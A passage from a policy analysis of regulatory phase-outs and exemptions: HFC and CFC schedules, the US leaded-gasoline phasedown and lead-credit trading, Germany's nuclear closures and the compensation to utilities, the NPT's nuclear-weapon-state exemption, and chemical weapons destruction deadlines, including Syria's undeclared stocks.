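HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment. An amendment was necessary because HFCs were not on the treaty's list of controlled substances, so a country that does not accept the amendment has no obligation to cut them.

Under the Kigali Amendment, the baseline for most developed countries is their average HFC consumption in 2011 to 2013 plus 15% of their HCFC cap, all measured by warming effect. They had to cut consumption to 90% of this baseline in 2019 and 60% in 2024. The limit falls to 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% in 2036. The final 15% is a permanent allowance, which makes the schedule a phase-down, unlike the CFC schedule, which ended at zero.

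In the United States, a law passed in 2020 required a similar reduction. The EPA again gave companies free allowances based on past activity, this time using each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, and set some aside for newcomers. Using the highest years protected companies that had had one bad year. But governments had already agreed on the Kigali cuts by 2017, so companies had a reason to raise their baselines from 2017 to 2019.

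### What other schedules would have changed

In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use would prevent 3.7 million deaths from skin cancer by 2075 and cost up to $40 billion over the following century. That is less than $11,000 per death avoided, compared with the $43 million to $76 million per life that the EPA had calculated for banning asbestos pipe. The periods and methods differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of several thousandfold. In later simulations, two-thirds of the ozone layer is gone by 2065 if CFCs are never limited and production grows by 3% a year. That growth rate is uncertain, because world production stayed below its 1974 peak until at least 1983, though American production was growing quickly again by 1987.

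The effect of changing the schedule is easier to calculate. The table shows the total CFC consumption allowed to a developed country from July 1989, in years of consumption at the 1986 rate. It excludes essential uses and assumes that countries used their full allowance.

| Schedule | Total allowed by end of 1999 | Total allowed by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 8.75 | 21.75 |
| London, 1990 | 6.95 | 6.95 |
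| Copenhagen, 1992 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ban from July 1989 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the long-run gain came from the London decision to end consumption instead of halving it. Moving the end date from 2000 to 1996 avoided another two years' worth of consumption. An immediate ban would have avoided five more, but it would have taken effect while the main substitutes were still being tested and before ICI's planned American plant could open.

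In 2007 the members tightened the HCFC schedule for developing countries. They had planned to freeze consumption in 2016 at the 2015 level and end it in 2040. They agreed instead to freeze it in 2013 at the average for 2009 and 2010, cut it in steps from 2015, and end it in 2030 apart from a small allowance for servicing. Pasfield and Paeffgen cite an EPA assessment that the stronger controls would reduce these countries' HCFC emissions by about 58%.

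The history of halons suggests that some deadlines could have been earlier still. In 1989 Hembra reported that no other fire-extinguishing substance had halon's useful properties. Yet developed countries had to end halon production and imports for ordinary uses in 1994, two years before the CFC deadline. Owners could keep their extinguishers and refill them with recycled gas, so production could stop before there was a good substitute for every use.

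## Two phase-outs that were accelerated: leaded gasoline and German nuclear power

The ozone treaty's members brought deadlines forward while companies were still developing some of the substitutes. The United States sped up its removal of lead from gasoline in 1985, and Germany sped up its closure of nuclear reactors in 2011. American refiners could make up for most of the lead by using equipment they already owned. Wind and solar farms could not be built in a few months, so German power companies replaced much of the lost nuclear power by burning more coal than they otherwise would have.

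### Leaded gasoline before 1985

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise its octane rating, a measure of how well fuel resists igniting too early in the engine. Lead harms children's brains and ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. In 1974 the EPA made most gas stations stock unleaded gasoline for new cars with converters. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded fuel until they scrapped the cars.

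The EPA also planned to start lowering the lead content of all gasoline in 1975 but delayed this until October 1979. Large refineries then had to average 0.5 grams of lead a gallon, or 0.8 for the first year if they made enough additional unleaded fuel. The average covered leaded and unleaded gasoline together, so a refinery that made equal amounts of each could still put a gram of lead in every leaded gallon. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) lists the looser limits for small refineries, which made up about 60% of the total.

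| Small refinery's gasoline output the year before (barrels a day) | Average lead allowed (grams per gallon) |
|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 2.65 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 2.15 |
| 10,001 to 15,000 | 1.65 |
| 15,001 to 20,000 | 1.30 |
| Over 20,000 | 0.80 |

Small refineries typically lacked the equipment to raise octane without lead, so removing it cost them more. Federal oil-price controls also favoured small refineries. The number of US refineries rose from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981, mostly because of new small ones, and fell back within two years after the controls ended. This makes it hard to tell how much the lead exemption helped keep small refineries open.

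In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the lead limits. Many refiners had fought lead regulation since the 1920s, but Loeb's *Leading the Charge* describes how they turned against the plan. Several large companies had already paid for equipment to replace lead and wanted their smaller competitors to face the same rule. As Stavins would expect, these incumbents supported a strict standard because it gave them an advantage, and in this case their interest coincided with public health.

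In October 1982 the EPA tightened the rules by setting a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. It also ended the special treatment of small refineries by July 1983, less than four years after that treatment began. Small refineries could instead buy from other refiners the right to use more lead.

The exemption for old cars lasted longer, and the EPA had underestimated one of its effects. It kept leaded gasoline on sale, so drivers whose cars required unleaded fuel could buy it too. Leaded gasoline cost about seven cents a gallon less at the pump, although it was less than two cents cheaper to make. A 1983 survey found that drivers were putting it in 15.5% of the cars that required unleaded. In most cars built after 1981, this "misfueling" raised hydrocarbon emissions by 500% and carbon monoxide emissions by 300%.

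### What the EPA expected from a faster schedule

In August 1984 the EPA proposed a limit of 0.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline from January 1986. The final rule, issued in March 1985, kept that date and added an interim limit of 0.5 grams from July 1985. Refiners had about ten months to cut lead by 91%.

Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) set out the agency's reasoning in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*. They used a model of the refining industry with about 350 equations to find the cheapest way of meeting fuel demand under each lead limit. The model indicated that refiners could comply using existing equipment, mainly by processing gasoline more intensively. The limit looked unachievable only in summer, and only under extremely unlikely combinations of problems.

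The EPA estimated that in 1986 the rule would cost $608 million, in 1983 dollars, and bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, including better fuel economy, less engine maintenance and lower medical costs. It expected the rule to keep 172,000 children that year below the blood-lead level at which doctors recommended follow-up tests. The EPA valued this at $3,500 per child, the average cost of treatment and remedial teaching, and assigned no value to preventing lasting brain damage.

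New studies also linked lead to high blood pressure in men. Including this effect would have added $5.9 billion in benefits for 1986, mostly from about 5,000 fewer deaths among white men aged 40 to 59. The EPA did not rely on that figure because other scientists had not had time to review the studies.

The agency also compared three schedules that all ended at 0.1 grams, so the differences between them show the value of reaching that limit sooner. The table gives present values for 1985 to 1987 in millions of 1983 dollars, assuming that the 0.1-gram limit would eliminate 80% of misfueling. It leaves out the benefits from lower blood pressure.

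| Schedule | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual: 0.5 in July 1985, 0.3 in 1986, 0.2 in 1987, 0.1 in 1988 | 793 | 2,778 | 1,985 |
| One step: 0.1 in January 1986 | 1,014 | 3,236 | 2,222 |
| Final rule: 0.5 in July 1985, 0.1 in January 1986 | 1,105 | 3,578 | 2,473 |

The final rule cost $312 million more than the gradual schedule and brought $800 million more in benefits, or $2.3 billion more with blood pressure effects included. Schwartz (1994) later wrote that the analysis had neutralised the argument about cost and moved the debate to timing.

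A complete ban would have eliminated lead fastest. According to Newell and Rogers, the EPA estimated that a ban in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million more than the 0.1-gram limit and bring another $193 million to $635 million in benefits. The agency held back because some old cars, trucks and farm machines might need a little lead to protect their valve seats, the rings the valves close against. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports that the EPA had concluded from three studies that such engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead a gallon. Other evidence suggested the risk was small. The US Army had switched many kinds of vehicles to unleaded fuel in the mid-1970s without a detectable increase in valve trouble.

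The ban took effect in 1996, when almost no lead was left in motor fuel. The EPA may have waited too long, but it had already cut the lead limit to about a tenth of its previous level, which left enough lead to protect old engines. Most of the health benefit therefore came before the ban.

### How refiners traded and banked lead

Under the 1982 rule, a refiner that used less lead than its limit allowed could sell the difference as credits to another refiner, which could then exceed its own limit.

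Suppose a large refinery and a small one each make 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter when the limit is 0.5 grams of lead a gallon. Each may use 5 million grams of lead. Replacing a gram with other sources of octane costs the large refinery 1 cent and the small one 6 cents. The large refinery cuts its lead to 0.3 grams a gallon and sells the unused 2 million grams for 3 cents each.

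| | Large refinery | Small refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Lead used (grams per gallon) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total lead used (grams) | 3 million | 7 million |
| Change in refining costs | $20,000 more | $120,000 less |
| Credits | Receives $60,000 | Pays $60,000 |
| Gain from the trade | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The two refineries still use 10 million grams between them, but at $100,000 less cost.

In 1985 refiners could also bank credits for later use. If the large refinery had kept its 2 million grams until 1986, it could have made 10 million gallons with 0.3 grams of lead per gallon instead of the new limit of 0.1. Other refiners could buy banked credits until the end of 1987. Refiners earned no credits for going below 0.1 grams, because the EPA did not want to encourage fuel that might damage old engines.

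Banking softened the 1986 deadline without allowing more lead in total, and it gave refiners a reason to cut lead early. The EPA therefore expected banking to slightly increase the benefits for children's health and to lower costs by 16% to 20% over the three years. Refiners began banking as soon as they could and saved rights to 10.6 billion grams of lead, more than the 7.0 to 9.1 billion the agency had predicted. By the second quarter of 1987, traded rights equalled more than half of all the lead refiners used.

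The system was harder to police than a fixed limit for each refinery. Large service stations found they could earn credits by mixing alcohol into leaded gasoline, because this added gallons without adding lead. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by early 1985, and twice as many a year later. Their reports were full of errors, and some refiners claimed credits for gasoline they had never made. Buyers could resell false credits several times before the EPA noticed. In 1987, after it began auditing refiners, the agency proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

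*Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) examines when 378 refineries installed isomerization units, which rearrange molecules in gasoline to raise its octane, between 1971 and 1995. A 10% increase in the strictness of the lead rules was associated with a roughly 40% higher chance that a refinery would install one. While trading was allowed, small and simple refineries were much less likely to invest than under individual limits, presumably because they could buy credits instead. Trading spared them an expensive investment, but from 1988 they had to meet the 0.1-gram limit on their own.

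The retirement of old cars reduced gasoline lead more than the refinery limits did. Newell and Rogers report that the limits accounted for about 36% of the fall from 1979 to 1988. Their share was more than half a million tons of lead, some of which children would otherwise have breathed in or swallowed with dust.

### The exemption for piston aircraft

The 1996 ban covers only motor vehicles. Small planes with piston engines still use a leaded fuel called 100LL, which may contain about 2.1 grams of lead a gallon, about twenty times the 1986 limit for cars. Aviation gasoline is now the largest US source of lead in the air (Ryan, 2026, *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan*). In 2023, the EPA formally found that lead emissions from these planes endanger public health.

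Aircraft engines need high-octane fuel, and the wrong fuel can make an engine fail in flight. This risk is a stronger reason for delay than valve wear in an old tractor. But aviation has been exempt for the thirty years since the ban on leaded gasoline for cars, and it still has no single replacement fuel approved for its whole fleet.

A 2024 law sets a goal of switching to unleaded aviation fuel by 2030. It also requires airports to keep selling leaded 100LL until the end of 2030 or until a suitable replacement is available there (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces this requirement through conditions on its airport grants. Gas stations in 1974, by contrast, had to stock the new unleaded fuel.

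The FAA's final transition plan, published on July 30, 2026, aims to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, with two more years for Alaska. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that the agency has not set firm start dates or detailed schedules for the nationwide switch. It expects to set them in late 2027, after comparing three competing fuels. None of the developers currently supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so a pilot could land at an airport that sells only an incompatible fuel.

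The 2030 goal is weaker than a sunset date because pilots will still be allowed to use leaded fuel after the airports' duty to sell it expires, unless regulators forbid it. The FAA's deputy administrator has already called the schedule aggressive.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany had 19 power reactors in 2000, when a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to close them. The resulting law of 2002 banned new reactors and gave each existing one a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years. The allowances totaled about 2,600 terawatt-hours, or roughly fifteen years of output at the 2000 rate. Owners could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones, much as refiners traded rights to use lead.

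The law set no closing dates. Owners could make a reactor's allowance last longer by running it less, and critics accused companies of running some old reactors slowly to keep them open until after the 2009 election. The winning coalition, under Chancellor Angela Merkel, was friendlier to nuclear power, and in late 2010 it gave the seven oldest of the 17 remaining reactors eight more years and the other ten 14 more years. In return, the companies were to pay into a fund for renewable energy. The government also introduced a tax on nuclear fuel.

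The extension lasted only a few months. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service after repeated faults. That summer parliament cancelled the additional allowances, permanently closed all eight and set closing dates between 2015 and 2022 for the other nine. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them running through the winter, until April 15, 2023, because Russia had cut its gas supplies.

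The final date of 2022 was close to what people had expected under the 2002 law. The 2011 decision sped up the phase-out mainly by undoing the extension and by closing eight reactors at once instead of waiting for each to use up its allowance.

### What the state owed the owners

The utilities E.ON, RWE and Sweden's Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of it in December 2016. The court ruled that the closures were not an expropriation because the state had not acquired the companies' property. It also ruled that parliament could respond to public concern after Fukushima, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors.

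The court held that the companies had no right to compensation for losing the extra years granted in 2010, because those years came from a political decision rather than the companies' own investment. It gave the 2002 allowances more protection because they were part of the compromise in which the companies had accepted the phase-out. The new closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall with allowances they could no longer use in their own reactors. They might have sold them to E.ON, but the court did not think they should have to depend on a competitor's offer.

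It also required the state to compensate owners for money they had spent on their reactors between late October 2010 and mid-March 2011 in reliance on the extension, even though that promise had lasted less than five months.

Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the court found it inadequate in 2020. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The companies dropped their remaining claims, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case. Much of this expense came from setting closing dates without checking whether each company could use its allowances in time.

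### What replaced the reactors

The payments covered only the owners' losses. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) tried to estimate the cost to everyone else as well. They used hourly data on power plants from 2010 to 2017 and a machine-learning model to predict how plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open.

In a hypothetical hour, Germany needs 60 gigawatts of electricity, and wind, solar and other renewables supply 15. If all its reactors are running, nuclear power supplies 20, which leaves 25 for fossil fuels and imports. Closing eight reactors cuts nuclear output to 12, so fossil fuels and imports must supply 33. The model predicts which plants supply the additional 8 gigawatts. The economists then estimated the pollution from those plants, the deaths it caused and the change in the cost of electricity.

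They found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output. The 2019 version of the paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year due to air pollution. That implies a value of about $8 million per death. The published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, and deaths are still the largest part. The low end of that range, for a single year, is more than the entire settlement with the utilities.

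These figures compare the closures with no phase-out at all. Under the 2002 law, some of the eight oldest reactors would have used up their allowances within a few years anyway, unless their owners had transferred more to them. Closing them early therefore cost less, relative to that law, than the full estimate. The figures are a better guide to the cost relative to the 2010 extension, which would have let all eight run for most of the decade.

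Defenders of the phase-out point out that between 2010 and 2017, Germany's yearly output from renewables rose by about 110 terawatt-hours, while nuclear output fell by about 65 and coal output fell slightly. This does not refute the estimate, because with more nuclear power and the same renewables, coal output could have fallen further. The defence works only if closing the reactors caused Germany to build more wind and solar power. The closures may have helped by strengthening political support and assuring investors that nuclear plants would not take their market. But the guaranteed prices that drove much of the expansion date from 2000, before the phase-out law, and the model takes renewable output as given.

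Another objection is that the estimate may overstate the climate harm. The EU caps carbon emissions from power plants across its member states, so more coal power in Germany could have meant fewer emissions elsewhere. The cap doesn't cover soot and other local pollution, which accounts for most of the estimated harm.

The main benefit of closing a reactor is that it can no longer have a serious accident. Suppose such an accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, more than double the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima. To be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closures would have to eliminate a yearly accident risk of 0.6% to 1.6%. Across eight reactors, that is one accident every 500 to 1,300 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, that released large amounts of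 radioactive material.

On that record, accident risk alone does not justify the closures. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha likewise conclude that policymakers would have had to overestimate the risk or cost of accidents significantly to justify them. But two accidents are too few to estimate a probability reliably, and a radioactive release near a large German city could cost more than €500 billion. Some people would also accept a higher average death toll to rule out a disaster that could make a region uninhabitable. Nuclear waste is another reason for closure, but a weaker one than it seems, because Germany has to store the waste from earlier decades either way.

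### Why the substitutes mattered

Each year of delay in phasing out leaded gasoline was certain to harm children, and refiners could replace the octane that lead provided for less than two cents a gallon. Some of the replacement octane came from additives, including MTBE, which later leaked from storage tanks into groundwater. California banned MTBE in 2004, and refiners could switch to ethanol without going back to lead. Trading also let the refineries with the best equipment make more of the early cuts in lead.

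Germany had no clean substitute of that size in the spring of 2011. It had coal plants that could run more hours, but their pollution killed people every year, whereas the reactors posed a small chance of a much larger disaster. More renewable power alone would not have solved this problem, because as long as coal plants are running, a reactor that stays open can displace some of their output.

The order of closure therefore mattered as much as the speed. In 2020 Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038, 16 years after the planned end of nuclear power. Closing coal plants first would have avoided many of the deaths from air pollution, but the risk of a nuclear accident would have lasted longer.

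## Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons

Germany could order its utilities to close reactors and compensate them afterwards. Nobody can give such an order to a sovereign state, so a treaty restricting weapons needs the consent of the states that own them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 eventually gained the consent of all five recognized nuclear-weapon states by letting them keep their nuclear weapons without an end date. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member and sets deadlines for owners to destroy them.

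### The bargain of 1968

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear state. The cut-off had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to qualify. India first tested a device in 1974 and would have to give up its weapons to join.

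Under Article II, non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV protects every member's right to civilian nuclear energy and requires members with the technology to help others obtain it. Article VI requires all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

The treaty's inspection duty is much more precise than its disarmament duty. Non-nuclear members must accept international inspections of their nuclear material. The original non-nuclear members had to begin negotiating the terms within 180 days of the treaty taking effect and have an agreement in force within another eighteen months. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline or target number of weapons and doesn't provide for inspections.

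The exemption also applies to the five states rather than to particular weapons, so they can replace old warheads with new ones and build more. An American utility, by contrast, could lose its exemption by rebuilding an old boiler. Changing the nuclear exemption would take an amendment, which all five must approve, while the ozone treaty's members can tighten a schedule over the objections of a minority.

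Lawyers and diplomats still disagree about how much Article VI requires. Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) takes the narrow view that members need only pursue negotiations, and criticises diplomats for describing the article as a binding commitment to disarm. An opinion article by InDepthNews (2026) cites the International Court of Justice, which advised in 1996 that the negotiations must lead to disarmament. The court's opinion is not binding, and even on its reading, the article sets no deadline after which the five would be in breach.

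### How the expiry date disappeared

The NPT originally set a date that could have put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states. Article X called for a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty's members would decide by majority, and the five had no veto.

When the conference met in 1995, many developing countries were disappointed with the progress on disarmament. Kimball and Rydell (2020) recount in *The NPT in 1995* that these countries feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear states keep their arsenals forever. Indonesia and South Africa proposed tying the extension to stronger review conferences and a list of disarmament goals. These included a treaty banning all nuclear tests by September 1996, negotiations to stop making material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts"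 to cut arsenals. Arab states also obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that without these side agreements possibly a third of the members would not have accepted indefinite extension. But the extension itself was unconditional. Under its operative sentence, which FAS (1996) reproduces, the treaty is to "continue in force indefinitely" because a majority favoured it. The extension therefore stands even though the test-ban treaty, opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force and negotiations on bomb material have not begun.

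The non-nuclear states gave up less than it might seem, however. A sunset date on the exemption alone would have ended the five's right to keep their weapons, but the date in Article X applied to the whole treaty. If the treaty had expired, every other member would have been released from its promise not to build a bomb, while the five would have kept their weapons.

Suppose a country values its neighbours' restraint at 10 and disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states at 15. If it and its allies refuse any extension without disarmament, it gets 25 if the five give in and nothing if the treaty lapses. Extending the treaty gives it 10 for certain. Refusal is worth the risk only if the chance of success is above 40%, and few governments in 1995 could have thought the chance was that high.

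A series of fixed extensions would have been a safer way to keep some leverage. Members could have preserved the ban on new nuclear states while forcing the five to defend their record again at each renewal. The drawback is that a country worried about the next vote might have started preparing a bomb in case the treaty ended. (Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar renewal vote for a treaty limiting AI training.)

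### The arsenals since then

The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT took effect in 1970, and the number rose to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The large reductions came with the end of the Cold War and through agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Unlike the NPT, these agreements set numerical limits. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026.

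The total number of warheads is still falling slightly, but this is now misleading. The table separates usable warheads from retired ones, using estimates from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

| Estimated warheads | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable, in the five recognised states | 9,124 | 9,235 |
| Usable, in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 490 | 510 |
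| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The number of usable warheads rose by 131, and the total fell only because the number of retired warheads dropped by 185. These figures are approximate, and a one-year change could partly reflect better information, but several governments' plans also suggest growth. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), France's president ordered an increase in warheads in March 2026, and Britain has raised its ceiling. Both countries have stopped publishing the size of their arsenals.

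China is the clearest example of what the exemption permits. It had at most a few dozen warheads at the cut-off date and has about 620 today. Its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's, and the NPT sets no numerical limit on it.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. They failed to adopt one at the conference that ended on May 22, 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022.

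The immediate obstacle to consensus was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward.

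By then, though, the draft had little left in it that would have constrained the five nuclear states. Although the United States, Russia and China had spent much of the month accusing one another over arsenals and arms-control talks, Flatoff and Kimball found that all five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their resistance to serious disarmament talks, along with the war with Iran.

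The UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators deleted or weakened, including a successor to New START, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. Many governments had wanted reassurance on that last principle in 1995. Even if the conference had succeeded, its document would therefore have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to less than earlier ones did. Members had agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and on 22 actions in 2010.

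The next conference is in 2031. If it fails too, the treaty will remain in force with its two classes of member. A dissatisfied country can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Like the expiry date, leaving is a poor way to put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states, because the country's neighbours would lose confidence that it isn't building a bomb.

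### Did the treaty entrench the five?

Critics argue that the NPT gave five countries a permanent legal privilege because they built nuclear weapons early. The treaty's text supports this argument on several points. It sets no end date for the five countries' status, lets them block any amendment, and allows their arsenals to grow. The treaty called for negotiations to end the arms race "at an early date", but more than half a century later all five are modernising their weapons.

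Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that the major powers would not have signed anything stricter. A declassified American account of the draft, in the National Security Archive, describes Articles I and II, which ban spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons, as "at the core" of the treaty. France and China did not join until 1992, even on terms that favoured them. A treaty that required the five nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date would probably have begun with no nuclear-armed members.

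Belarus made a version of this defence in 1995. It had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up and, like Ukraine and Kazakhstan, had agreed to give them up. In the record published by the UN (1995), its delegate conceded that the treaty reflected the balance of interests at the time of signing. But he thought the break-up would have been far more dangerous without it, and called the treaty the only possible basis for complete nuclear disarmament.

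President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT explains only part of the difference, because bombs are expensive and many countries that could have built them rely on American protection. But inspections and a common legal rule made it easier for a government to forgo the bomb without fearing that its neighbours were secretly building one.

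The three tests for entrenchment give an unusual result here. The five nuclear-weapon states have kept their weapons much longer than the non-nuclear states hoped, and newcomers face a far higher barrier. That kind of barrier kept cleaner plants out of the coal industry, but here it keeps out additional nuclear powers, which is the treaty's main benefit. The third test is whether the five would have had fewer weapons without the exemption, and there is little reason to think so. They built their weapons because they feared one another, and France and China had not yet joined the treaty in many of the years when arsenals grew fastest.

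The defence therefore explains well why the treaty recognised five nuclear states, but not why members had to make that arrangement permanent in 1995, since the treaty allowed them to choose a fixed period by majority vote.

### Dated destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off. A country that owned thousands of tonnes of nerve agent in 1997 had to accept the same ban as one that had never owned any. It could not make, acquire or use chemical weapons from the day it joined, and the only allowance it received was time to destroy its existing stockpile.

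Few members declared stockpiles. Russia had the largest, at about 40,000 tonnes, followed by the United States with nearly 28,000. Syria later declared about 1,300 tonnes and India about 1,000, while South Korea, Albania, Libya and Iraq had smaller stocks or remnants.

For the most dangerous category, the Convention set four steps, counted from its entry into force in April 1997. Both large owners fell behind.

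| Share to be destroyed | Treaty deadline | United States reached it | Russia reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | Before the deadline | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | 2023 | 2017 |

Members could extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia about 62%. Russia was short of money and relied partly on foreign aid to build its destruction plants. In the United States, people living near the storage depots in Kentucky and Colorado opposed burning the weapons, and Congress made the army develop other methods. The Kentucky plant then took four years to eliminate the last 500 or so tonnes, according to Inquirer News' *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone*.

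The Convention did not allow an extension beyond 2012. When it became clear that the two countries would miss that date, the other members voted in late 2011 to require detailed plans, new completion dates and regular progress reports, but imposed no penalty. The United States committed to finishing by September 30, 2023, as Israel National News reports, and destroyed its last munition on July 7 of that year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, announced that it had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, 72,304.34 tonnes in total (OPCW, 2023).

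### Why a missed deadline was still useful

The American chemical weapons stockpile lasted sixteen years past its original deadline for destruction, longer than the whole phase-out of CFCs in developed countries. The delay gave the owners of chemical weapons much less than the NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states, though its length alone makes it look like another exemption that powerful incumbents managed to prolong.

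Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that missed the deadline for destroying its chemical weapons still could not legally add to its stockpile or use it. Inspectors checked what the state had declared and watched the destruction, so other members could see the stockpile shrink. In 2012 the United States still had nearly 3,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and every tonne it destroyed reduced its advantage over countries that had none. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty placed no comparable restriction on China, whose nuclear arsenal grew under the treaty.

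After the deadline passed in 2012, the burden of justification also shifted to the United States and Russia, which had no right to their remaining chemical weapons and had to explain at regular intervals why they had not finished destroying them. Under the NPT, non-nuclear states instead have to persuade the five nuclear-weapon states to make a new commitment, and all five can refuse while remaining members in good standing.

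The delay could still have encouraged other countries to treat their own deadlines lightly, because two powerful countries went unpunished for missing a deadline they had accepted. Old munitions can also leak, so people living near the depots were at risk for longer. Open burning or dumping at sea would have been faster and cheaper, but the Convention bans both because they endanger people and the environment.

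### Weapons that Syria did not declare

A destruction schedule works only on weapons that inspectors know about. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. In 2014, an international operation removed the chemicals that Syria had declared, and OPCW (2026) confirms that all of them were destroyed.

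President Bashar al-Assad's government had kept other chemical weapons. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that the government used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that chlorine was used in Douma a year later. Chlorine is particularly difficult to control because the Convention forbids using it as a weapon but lets members own it for industry. No destruction schedule could remove it from a country that needs it to treat water.

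In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its earlier declaration. Syria did neither, and according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021. The suspension did not make Assad reveal the weapons, and inspectors gained proper access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets of the types used in earlier attacks. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that the new government then declared another production facility and two storage sites. The government recovered its rights in July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The search is far from over. According to the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate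 Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a UN official had earlier told the Security Council that more than 100 sites might have been involved, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

Syria is evidence that the 2023 milestone did not mark the end of chemical weapons, but it is not an example of transition relief becoming permanent. Assad kept his weapons by lying about them, and an immediate ban would have been just as easy to evade. Because the prohibition applied to every member, any hidden shell was a violation, which gave the other members grounds to act. Members of the NPT would have no such grounds to suspend one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states for keeping a warhead.

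### How much military value explains

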